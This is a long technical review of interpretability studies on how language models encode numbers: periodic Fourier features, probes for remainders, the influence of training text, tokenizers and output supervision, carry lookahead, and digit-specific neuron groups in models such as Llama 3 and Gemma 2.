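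$$\frac{1}{(T-1)\,\text{cond}(S_W)} \cdot \frac{\Phi_T}{N\lambda_{\min}} \;\le\; \lambda_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the within-class scatter in the direction where it is smallest, and $\text{cond}(S_W)$ is the ratio of the largest such scatter to the smallest. In one of their models, this ratio was 8,569. For $T = 10$, the upper bound is then about 77,000 times the lower one, so the Fourier power says almost nothing about whether a probe will work.

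The claim that no probe can beat chance without a peak is slightly too strong. Suppose that 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and that 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so there is no power at period 2, but a probe that labels negative values even and positive values odd gets four of the six right. Equal averages do rule out a perfect linear probe. The exception makes little difference to the experiments because they use logistic regression, whose best fit ignores the embedding when the groups are the same size and have equal averages.

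### Changing the training text

To find out which properties of text produce peaks and which produce readable remainders, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They kept the model, the optimizer and the Llama 3 tokenizer the same and changed only what the model could learn from the text:

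- They limited how many numbers the model could see together. They cut the text into segments with at most eight, two or one number tokens, and blocked attention between segments.
- They shortened the context, so that the model saw only 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens at a time.
- They swapped the numbers in each text for a run of numbers from other documents. The numbers still followed one another in a realistic order, but no longer matched the words around them.
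- They replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that each number stayed as common as before.

The table shows how well a linear probe could then read $n$ mod 10 from the embeddings:

| Training text | Kappa at $T = 10$ |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| 64 tokens of context | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
| 8 tokens of context | 51.7% |
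| 4 tokens of context | 47.4% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% |
| 2 tokens of context | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped | 28.8% |
| Numbers replaced at random | Chance |

The Fourier peaks were nearly the same in every run. With random replacement, 350 and 351 appear in the same contexts and differ only in how common they are, so frequency must produce the peaks. This is probably because these models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a number's embedding has to reflect how often that number is the right prediction. But frequency may not be the only source of the peaks in ordinary training, because embeddings from which a number's remainders can be read also have peaks.

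The low score with swapped numbers shows that much of the information about remainders comes from the words around a number. For example, people probably write "about 350" more often than "about 347", and a model can learn from such differences which numbers are alike.

The run with one number per segment is the strongest evidence that a model doesn't need to learn arithmetic before a probe can read remainders from it. No two numbers appear together, so the model can't learn to add from sums in the text. A probe could still read whether a number was even with a kappa of 85.9%, and its last digit with a kappa of 45.0%.

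The source of the other 40 points is less clear. Fu and colleagues attribute them to interactions between numbers, but cutting the text between numbers also shortens the context, which lowers the score by itself. The interactions could also come from many things, including lists, date ranges, actual sums, or the two tokens of a long number such as 347618. Some of the difference may therefore come from arithmetic in the text.

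Even on the original text, the model learned some remainders much better than others. Kappa was 96.1% for $T = 2$, 63.5% for $T = 5$ and 34.9% for $T = 4$, and close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. Oddly, 5 was harder than 10, even though the last digit determines both remainders. One possible explanation is that a probe for $T = 5$ has to put 2 and 7 in the same group, although they are on opposite sides of a circle of period 10. Only the waves of period 5 and 2.5 help the probe group them.

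### How co-occurrence can produce circles

These runs show that context matters, but not why it would place numbers on circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for months and years. It starts from the observation that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. April and May appear together about as often as June and July, relative to how common each month is.

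Methods such as word2vec, which learn word vectors from neighbouring words, capture this pattern. For two words $i$ and $j$, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that they appear near each other, and $P_iP_j$ the probability expected if they were unrelated. The inner product of their vectors then approximates

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

which is positive for words that appear together more often than by chance. If $M_{ij}$ depends only on the interval between two months, every row of the twelve-by-twelve table is the previous row shifted by one place. Any table of this kind breaks down into sines and cosines, so the vector of each month consists of waves evaluated at its position in the year. When the association fades steadily with distance, the slowest waves are the strongest. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year and puts the months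 on a circle.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on vectors for 25,000 words, which they computed from English Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, because the last year doesn't lead back to the first. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that those years break the pattern. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

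The circle doesn't require months to appear together. When Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Other seasonal words link the months indirectly. For example, "ski" appears more with December than with August. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order. This may be how Fu and colleagues' model learned about remainders from one number at a time, since two numbers that never appear together can still share contexts.

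The explanation doesn't directly account for periods of 2, 5 and 10. If the association between two numbers simply weakened as the difference between them grew, waves with shorter periods would be steadily weaker, and no period would stand out. A peak at 10 would require 347 to share more contexts with 357 than with 352. That is plausible, but Karkada and colleagues didn't test it, because they studied months, years and US states. Round numbers also violate their theory's assumption that no position on the scale is special.

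In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into digits, Karkada and colleagues took the vector at the last digit of each year. Years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar vectors, which they attribute to the tokenizer. In a model that splits digits, a pattern with a period of 10 or 100 can therefore come from the tokens themselves, in addition to what the model learns from the statistics of text.

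### Different networks, same text

Text statistics affect a network only if it learns them, and some networks don't. Fu and colleagues trained other types of model, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the LSTM, on the same text with the same tokenizer. All three are recurrent models, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward. The LSTM dates from 1997, and the other two are recent. Fu and colleagues also compared two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights in training. One was the widely used AdamW, and the other was the newer Muon.

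| Model | Kappa at $T = 10$, Muon | Kappa at $T = 10$, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | Not tested | Near chance |

The spectra all have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter is about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may contain little about numbers beyond how common they are. Word2vec, a much simpler model, reaches a kappa of 29.3% on the same text.

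A four-layer LSTM did no better than the original with twelve layers, so depth doesn't explain the failure. Adding residual connections, as in a transformer, lets each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. This change raised kappa to 85% for $T = 2$ and 39% for $T = 10$, and reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class scatter from 8,569 to 1,048. Recurrence therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning remainders, though it isn't clear why residual connections matter so much.

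Neither optimizer is better for every model, but the choice of optimizer changes the transformer's score by 13 points. A difference in optimizers could therefore also explain a gap between two released models.

### Remainders in released models

Models with much more training have much more readable remainders. Fu and colleagues ran the same probe on the single-token numbers of eight pretrained models. The table gives kappa in percent, and negative values mean slightly worse than chance:

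| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 5 | Mod 10 | Mod 4 | Mod 3 | Mod 9 | Mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
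| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

The order of the columns roughly follows how much of the number each remainder depends on. The last digit determines the remainder for 2, 5 and 10, and the last two digits determine it for 4. The remainders for 3 and 9 depend on the sum of all the digits, and the remainder for 7 depends on every digit in a less regular way.

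Model size helps with the harder remainders, but it isn't the only factor. Only DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the eight models, does well on 7. However, Mamba 2.8B does far better on 3 than Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has more than twice as many parameters.

A preference for round numbers has no period of 3 or 7, so it is difficult to explain these results that way. They might come from subtler patterns in how numbers appear together in text, or from the arithmetic in the training data. A model that represents these periods doesn't necessarily use them to add. Arora and colleagues found no neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that clearly tracked remainders after division by 3 during addition, although a probe can read those remainders almost perfectly from the embeddings of the closely related Llama 3 8B.

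The similarity between models goes beyond remainders. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings of models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Numbers with similar embeddings in one model tended to have similar embeddings in the others, and this agreement was stronger for numbers than for randomly chosen tokens. The 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were also the same in every model, though Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the size of the largest set on which all the models agreed.

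In ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, a probe based on sine waves could also usually recover a number's exact value with more than 90% accuracy, in most layers of six models. The text-statistics view predicts this, since the periodic features should not be limited to sums. But the residual stream carries the number's embedding forward through the layers, so a model that had learned these features in order to add would probably have them in ordinary sentences too.

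All the models in this comparison have single tokens for 0 to 999, so it doesn't test the effect of splitting numbers differently.

### Whether readable remainders help with addition

Even if text produces Fourier peaks, the peaks may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues have some evidence on this. They fine-tuned the transformer trained on the original text and the one trained with random numbers on sums with numbers of up to six or nine digits. Both models had Fourier peaks, but only the one trained on the original text had readable remainders, and it learned addition much faster.

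This result shows that peaks alone don't give a model the same initial advantage. The remainders may not explain the difference, though, because random replacement also destroys everything else a model could learn about numbers, including which ones are larger.

A smaller experiment changes the embeddings directly. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained a probe based on sine waves to read a number's exact value from its embedding. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting these four embeddings to fit the pattern of the others reduced the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the pattern helps the model add, but the test covered only four numbers.

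They also found that OLMo 2 32B adds well even though its embeddings show little sign of sine waves and the same probe does poorly on them. It gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. The model may build periodic features in later layers, much as GPT-J's first layer puts numbers into a more helical form. But a model can add accurately without strongly periodic embeddings, and training on text doesn't always produce them.

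Fu and colleagues used the Llama 3 tokenizer for all their runs on text, so these runs can't show whether a model whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits would learn the same features from the same text. Fu and colleagues varied the tokenizer in other experiments, with models trained only on addition.

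## The view that the tokenizer decides what a model learns to compute

Llama 3 writes 633522, the answer to 347618 + 285904, as two tokens, 633 and 522. Gemma 2 writes it as six, one for each digit, and a model with a token for every six-digit number would write it as one. The three models would therefore have to compute different amounts of the answer in each forward pass. On the tokenizer view, this difference determines which number features a model learns.

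### The remainder in each output token

With three-digit chunks, the sum splits into two smaller ones. If we number the chunks from the right, starting at 0, then $a_0 = 618$ and $a_1 = 347$. Fu and colleagues write each output token as

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry from the chunk to the right, which is 0 or 1, and $\gamma_0 = 0$. The last token comes from 618 + 904 = 1522, which leaves 522 and a carry of 1. The first token comes from 347 + 285 + 1 = 633.

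With one token per digit, the same formula holds with 10 in place of 1000:

| Place | Sum | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 4 = 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 9 = 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Thousands | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundred thousands | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 0 |

When one token holds the whole answer, the model doesn't need to compute a remainder. A training example such as 347 + 231 = 578 is consistent with addition that wraps round at 1000, at 1111 or never. Fu and colleagues therefore expect addition in chunks to push different models towards the same periodic features, and addition with single tokens to allow different ones.

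They argue that learning sums modulo 1000 favours periods that divide 1000, such as 2, 5 and 10. In their models, this pressure acts directly on the embeddings, which also score the possible output tokens.

The formula does not fully support that last step. Fu and colleagues reason that training raises the total Fourier power at the frequencies $1/1000, 2/1000, \dots, 999/1000$. But these are all the nonzero frequencies that a table of 1,000 embeddings has, so high power there only means that the embeddings differ from one another. Addition modulo 1000 also works on circles with other periods, just as the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 used periods unrelated to decimal digits. The formula explains why circles would be useful, but not why models should prefer a period of 10 to a period of, say, 1000/142 (about 7.04).

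The formula also assumes the chunks line up from the right. Llama 3 splits numbers from the left, so 1234567 ends in the token 7, while 285904 ends in 904. The output tokens are still remainders (the last token of a seven-digit answer is that answer modulo 10), but the model has to realign the digits of the two numbers before adding them.

### Training on nothing but addition

To test the idea without the influence of text, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from random weights on addition alone. They trained each model on 3 billion tokens and computed the loss only on the answer tokens. They used two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds each.

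In one version of the task, the numbers had up to nine digits, so many of them took two or three tokens. Accuracy rose smoothly to almost 100% on both the training examples and new sums. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed sharp peaks at the expected periods, and a linear probe could recover the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. The results depended on the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW and one seed, the model memorised the training examples and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, quickly learned to solve new sums. With the other seed, it never learned to solve new sums. The remainder probes stayed near chance.

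Fu and colleagues also tried to place the embeddings on a circle with ten directions, one for each last digit. This circular probe identified the last digit of 84% of test numbers for a model trained on the long sums and 11% for one trained on the short sums, compared with 10% for guessing.

The AdamW run that learned to solve new sums is the most informative of the single-token runs. A model can memorise sums without using remainders, so their absence in the other runs is unsurprising. The model in this AdamW run did learn to add, but remainders apparently could not be read from its embeddings. Similarly, the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch on single-token sums added quite well but showed no periodic peaks.

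However, the two tasks differ in more than the number of tokens. Only 500,500 sums have an answer of at most 999, and each model went through them about 1,000 times. Numbers of up to nine digits give about $10^{18}$ possible sums, which is far too many to memorise, and this alone may have forced the models to find a general method.

### Other number bases

If the periods come from the arithmetic, they should change with the base. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16:

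| Base | Remainders that a probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The base-15 result is good evidence that a model's periods can come from the way numbers are written. The model was trained on no text, so neither base-10 text nor people's preference for round numbers could have produced a period of 3 or 15.

Fu and colleagues conjecture that the Chinese remainder theorem explains the failure in base 16. The theorem implies that if two numbers have no common factor, a third number's remainders after division by each of them determine its remainder after division by their product. Since 10 is 2 × 5, a model can find the last digit of 7 + 5 by solving two easier problems. Both numbers are odd, so the answer is even. Their remainders after division by 5 are 2 and 0, so the answer's remainder is 2, and the only even digit with that remainder is 2.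 Base 15 splits into 3 × 5 in the same way, but 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and can't be split into smaller numbers with no common factor.

The conjecture is plausible, but the base-16 result poses a problem for the wider argument. Output tokens in base 16 are also remainders, so the formula for chunked addition implies that periodic features would be as useful to a model there as in base 10. If the model learned to add in base 16, the result shows that having a modulus isn't enough to make remainders readable. Otherwise, the comparison provides little evidence about either theory.

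A failed probe also doesn't rule out circles. The Fourier peaks in base 16 were at arbitrary frequencies, and on a circle with an unrelated period, even and odd numbers can be mixed all the way round. The network trained modulo 113 had circles although 113 is prime, so models may learn different periods when the modulus has no suitable factors.

Experiments with more bases would help test the conjecture. If it is right, base 12 should favour periods of 3 and 4, base 14 should favour periods of 2 and 7, and a prime base such as 13 should behave like base 16.

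### A missing modulus or rare tokens

Fu and colleagues also compared two models that learned six-digit addition with different tokenizers. One tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, and the other gave most six-digit numbers a single token. Only the model with three-digit chunks developed the peaks and the readable remainders.

This removes the difference in the number of possible sums, but the model with six-digit tokens may have failed because each token appeared too rarely in its training data. A tokenizer for whole six-digit numbers needs up to a million number tokens, while three-digit chunks need only 1,000. If these runs also used 3 billion tokens, each six-digit token would appear only about 1,500 times on average, compared with about 2 million times for each three-digit token.

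Independent evidence indicates that large number vocabularies make arithmetic harder to learn. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports experiments on models with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained on a single task. On three tasks, a tokenizer with one token per digit did best and one with three-digit chunks did poorly. Both tokenizers have a modulus, so the lack of one can't explain the gap. *Number Cookbook* also points out that numbers are spread more evenly over their tokens than words are, and that the number of possible tokens grows exponentially with chunk length. A model therefore sees each token about a tenth as often with each digit added to the chunks.

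Rare tokens can't explain the failure with three-digit numbers, though, because each number appeared more than a million times in that experiment. Repetition of the same sums might explain that failure, but not the one with six-digit addition. The lack of a modulus would explain both, which is a point in favour of that explanation, but each failure may have had its own cause.

A fairer test would keep the single tokens from 0 to 999 and change only the rule of addition. One model would learn ordinary sums, and the other would learn sums that wrap round at 1000, so that 618 + 904 gives 522. Both models could then have the same vocabulary and the same amount of practice per token. If remainders could be read from only the second model, the modulus would be the likely cause.

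Even then, models wouldn't need a modulus to get these features, since they can also learn them from text without sums. Fu and colleagues describe chunked addition as a second way for models to develop readable remainders, alongside learning from patterns in text.

### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

In ordinary models, the tokenizer determines both how the model reads numbers and how it writes them. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that writing matters more, because of what they call output supervision. Training compares the model's prediction with one token at a time. If a model writes 578 as a single token, it gets one training signal for the whole number, even if only one digit was wrong. A model that writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens gets a signal for each digit, and can put off computing the later digits until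 it has to write them.

To separate reading from writing, they trained four kinds of small transformer on sums with answers up to 999. The models had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and the same vocabulary of 1,003 tokens, which contained every number from 0 to 999. Baeumel and colleagues could therefore present the same sum in four ways:

| Model reads | Model writes | The sum 347 + 231 |
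|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =, then 5, 7, 8 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 347, +, 231, =, then 5, 7, 8 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =, then 578 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 347, +, 231, =, then 578 |

The main experiment reversed the digits, so that 578 became 875 and the models that write numbers digit by digit started with the units. This order removes the need to look ahead, because a carry always comes from a digit the model has already dealt with.

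Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 models, covering ten random seeds and a range of training settings. At the setting they chose for comparison, models that write numbers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, and models that write whole numbers did not, regardless of how they read the input. They conclude that output tokenization drives the difference.

Their accuracy figures are less clear-cut. For each kind, they chose the five most accurate models and tested them on 500 new sums:

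| Model reads | Model writes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% |

Among models that write whole numbers, switching the input from whole numbers to digits raises accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9%, about as much as switching the output does, so the input matters too. These scores may differ from the training curves because the best models that read digits and write whole numbers used a learning rate ten times higher than the one in the main comparison. Writing whole numbers makes the task harder to learn, but a model that reads digits can still learn it with suitable settings.

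The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to recover each digit of the answer at the "=" sign, just before the model starts to write. Which digits the probes could recover depended on how the model writes numbers, regardless of how it reads them. In models that write digits, the probes could recover only the first digit to be written. In the last layer, probes for the other two were right between 10% and 18% of the time, where chance is 10%. In models that write whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer, though the units digit was less clear in those that also read whole numbers.

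They had predicted this from their minimal computation hypothesis, which is that a model computes what its current output token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more.

However, the input did make a difference when Baeumel and colleagues probed for each digit's position on a circle. The probe found all three digits in the models that read digits and write whole numbers, but it failed in the models that both read and write whole numbers. They suggest that those models store the answer in some other form. This fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that learning single-token addition from scratch needn't produce circles, although the models where the probe failed were also the least accurate.

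### Writing the largest digit first

People and ordinary language models write the leftmost digit first. A model that writes the answer 578 digit by digit has to compute whether the tens will produce a carry before it can write the 5. Training doesn't reward it for computing the 7 at that point, but the 5 depends partly on the same information.

Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the digits in normal order. The table shows how often a linear probe in the last layer could read the digits that the model had yet to write:

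| Model reads | Digit | Smallest digit first | Largest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

All these models write digits, and the ones probed in normal order got every test sum right. The models that read digits therefore handled every carry correctly, even though a probe could rarely identify the next digit. This is possible because a carry contains much less information than a digit. If all pairs of digits are equally common, knowing only whether the tens produce a carry lets you guess the tens digit of the answer correctly at most 19% of the time.

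The models that read whole numbers represent far more of the answer than they need for the carry. Baeumel and colleagues emphasise that later digits become more readable in both cases, which supports their claim that models look ahead when the task requires it. But the gap between 29% and 69% comes from the input, so output tokenization doesn't fully determine what these models represent. The gap may arise because a model with a single embedding for 347 gets information about all its digits at once, while a model that reads 3, 4 and 7 has to collect it from three positions.

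### Looking one digit ahead

Released models also seem to look ahead, but only a short way. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits at once. They trained probes to read each digit of a three-digit answer when the model was about to write the answer's first token. The probes could read every digit in Llama 3. In Mistral and Gemma, they could read the hundreds digit and, less reliably, the tens digit, but they were right about the units digit less than 24% of the time in every layer.

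They propose that models estimate each carry by looking only at the next pair of digits. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so 1 carries into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the units. A model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

Tests on specially chosen sums support this. Mistral and Gemma did well on the first digit of the answer when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, but made many more mistakes when the tens digits added up to 9. The models made these mistakes both when there was a carry from the units, as in 246 + 155, and when there wasn't, as in 256 + 142.

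The overall accuracy fits the one-digit rule less well than Baeumel and colleagues claim. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. But they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. If the digits are evenly distributed, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, and guessing in those cases gives an overall accuracy of 95%. Gemma does better than that, so it probably also uses some information about the units. Mistral gets 94.6% without an example and 97.5% with one.

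Llama 3 has a similar limit at the boundary between its tokens. Baeumel and colleagues gave it sums such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016, where it has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so the carry into the first token depends on the tens. Llama 3's accuracy on the last digit of the first token fell sharply in such cases. It did well when the hundreds digits alone determined the carry, as in 347618 + 285904, where 6 and 9 add up to 15.

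So Llama 3 computes all three digits of the token it is writing but only part of the next one. We would expect this from output supervision, since the boundary of what the model computes moves with the token boundary. The one-digit lookahead occurs with both kinds of tokenizer, so it needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that longer chains of carries are rare in training.

### Digit pathways in released models

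If output tokens determine what a model computes, models that write a number as a single token should have a mechanism that computes all its digits at once. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which have tokens for three-digit numbers, and in Gemma 2 9B, which doesn't.

They gave each model 1,000 addition and 1,000 subtraction problems that required no carrying or borrowing. For each neuron in the relevant MLP layers, they measured how well its activation separated prompts by the calculation in one digit place, such as 7 + 1 in the units place. Neurons that scored above a threshold formed the group for that place. They then tested each group with the same kind of swap that changed 578 to 573 in Llama 3 8B.

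The table shows how often a replacement produced exactly the intended answer, over 200 pairs of additions:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B also have separate groups for the three places, but the groups control the answer much less in Llama 3 70B. Its rates for subtraction were between 7.5% and 20.5%. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds and reported the best one for each group, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

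When a replacement had an effect, it mostly affected the intended digit. Swapping the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B added 46 percentage points to the probability of the intended answer and only 5 to that of the answer with both the hundreds and the tens changed. Swapping the units group was less precise, adding 31 points to the probability of the intended answer and 11 to that of the answer with a changed tens digit.

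The groups don't seem to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues took the units group's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, and put them into 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 8B then favoured 572 over 582, so the swap changed the units digit without adding a carry to the tens. Some other part of the model presumably computes and adds carries.

Gemma 2 9B looks very different when it writes the first digit. Its group for the hundreds contains 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer from layer 28 onward. It also has a large group for the tens in layers 28 to 31, which then shrinks drastically, and no group for the units. Baeumel and colleagues (2026) summarise this as one pathway, compared with three in the other models, but the short-lived tens group still matters because it is in the right place to estimate the carry and matches the one-digit lookahead.

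Swapping the hundreds group in Gemma 2 raised the probability of the other sum's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the group is specialised, because the swap replaces most of each layer, and Baeumel and colleagues call the result somewhat trivial. Gemma 2 has no units group, which is better evidence for output supervision. The model has processed the units digits of both numbers by this point, but no neuron tracks their sum strongly enough to pass the threshold.

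Neither result shows whether the digits lie on circles, because a neuron that responds to numbers ending in one particular digit and a neuron that follows a wave of period 10 could both pass the test.

### Isolating the tokenizer in large models

Released models differ in more than their tokenizers, so Gemma 2's output tokens may not be the only reason it lacks a units group. The small models avoid this problem, but they learned only short sums. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the same reasoning about output supervision applies at any size, but accept that there is no direct evidence from large models yet. They also limit the claim to ordinary next-token training. A model that first writes out 618 + 904 as a separate step has less to compute in each forward pass, whatever its tokenizer, and reinforcement learning can reward a whole solution instead of each token.

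Of the 120 papers they surveyed, only 11 mentioned how models split numbers. Three of those compared different tokenizers and discussed what the difference meant for the comparison. None treated tokenization as a choice about the output.

Of the other 109 papers, 20 tested only one kind of model, and six used models whose tokenizers Baeumel and colleagues couldn't determine. The remaining 83 compared the two kinds without mentioning the difference. The survey doesn't show that any of these 83 reached a wrong conclusion, and the tokenizer may hardly matter in some of them, but readers can't tell which.

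Their inspection of public vocabularies also clarifies some cases that other sources do not. It lists Gemma 3 as using one token per digit, like Gemma 2. Phi-3 also does this, but Phi-4 has tokens for longer numbers. The rule therefore changed between versions of Phi, as it did in Llama, along with much else about the models.

Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* is the closest thing to a controlled comparison on ordinary text. It compares models trained on the same mix of data with different number tokenizers. Because a larger vocabulary needs more embeddings, the researchers adjusted the number of layers to keep the total parameter count roughly equal, so depth varied slightly along with the tokenizer. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues cite this work as showing that single-digit tokens did best on simple arithmetic. That result concerns accuracy, and two models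 can be equally accurate with very different representations.

No published study appears to have trained language models on the same text with only the number tokenizer changed and compared their periodic features. Fu and colleagues could do this by training their 300-million-parameter transformer twice on the same educational web pages, once with numbers split into three-digit chunks and once with single digits, and looking for a helix in the later layers of both models.

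Researchers can also compare tokenizers by changing the tokenizer of an existing model, which takes less compute than repeating all of pretraining. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* describes using cross-tokenizer distillation, in which a model with one tokenizer learns from a model with another, to control how numbers are split. But a model made this way could inherit periodic features from the original, so finding the same features in both wouldn't show that each tokenizer leads to them independently.

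## Whether the helix and the heuristics are rival accounts

Kantamneni and Tegmark followed Nikankin and colleagues in studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. In both sets of experiments, the models read every number as one token, so the tokenizer can't explain why one group found a rotating helix and the other a bag of heuristics. The studies differ in other ways:

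| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model they studied most closely | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
| Numbers in the prompts | 0 to 99 | 0 to 300 |
| Main operations | Addition | All four |
| Prompt | A short instruction, then the sum | The sum alone |
| What they measured in a neuron | Its value before the nonlinear function | Its value after the nonlinear function |

The most important difference between the helix and heuristics studies may be what they measured, because the same neuron can look like a wave before the nonlinear function and like a heuristic rule after it.

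### How a rule can be a sum of waves

Suppose that a neuron has a value of 1 when $a+b$ ends in 2, and 0 otherwise. This is a simple rule, but it is also exactly a sum of waves. With $m = a+b-2$, the neuron's value is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left[1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\frac{2\pi m}{5} + 2\cos\frac{2\pi m}{10/3} + 2\cos\frac{2\pi m}{5/2} + \cos\frac{2\pi m}{2}\right]$$

For 37 + 45 = 82, $m$ is 80, so every cosine is 1 and the total is 1. For a sum of 81, the cosines cancel and the total is 0.

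The helix has circles of period 10, 5 and 2, but none of period 10/3 or 5/2. The three periods that the helix and this neuron share account for five ninths of the variation in the neuron's value. The helix would therefore describe the neuron only partly, though well enough to make it look periodic.

The activation of a neuron that fires for results from 80 to 90 is made up mostly of longer waves. If all results from 0 to 199 are weighted equally, periods of 20 or more account for about 82% of its variation. But that variation is spread over many periods, and the helix, which has a line and four circles, captures only about 15% of the total. So range neurons are much harder to describe as part of a helix than last-digit neurons.

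Even so, both neurons could take their input from a helix. The last-digit neuron's value before the nonlinear function might be a single wave of period 10, which is 1 for sums ending in 2 and 0.81 for sums ending in 1 or 3. If the neuron subtracts 0.9 and the nonlinear function removes negative values, only the sums ending in 2 remain. The range neuron could do the same with the circle of period 100, where the numbers from 80 to 90 are close together, and use the helix's linear term to exclude 180 to 190.

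A group of such neurons can also write to a helix. Suppose there is one neuron for each last digit, and each neuron adds to the residual stream the point for its digit on a circle of period 10. Whichever neuron fires, the residual stream then has the correct position on the circle, as if the model had rotated one number by the angle of the other.

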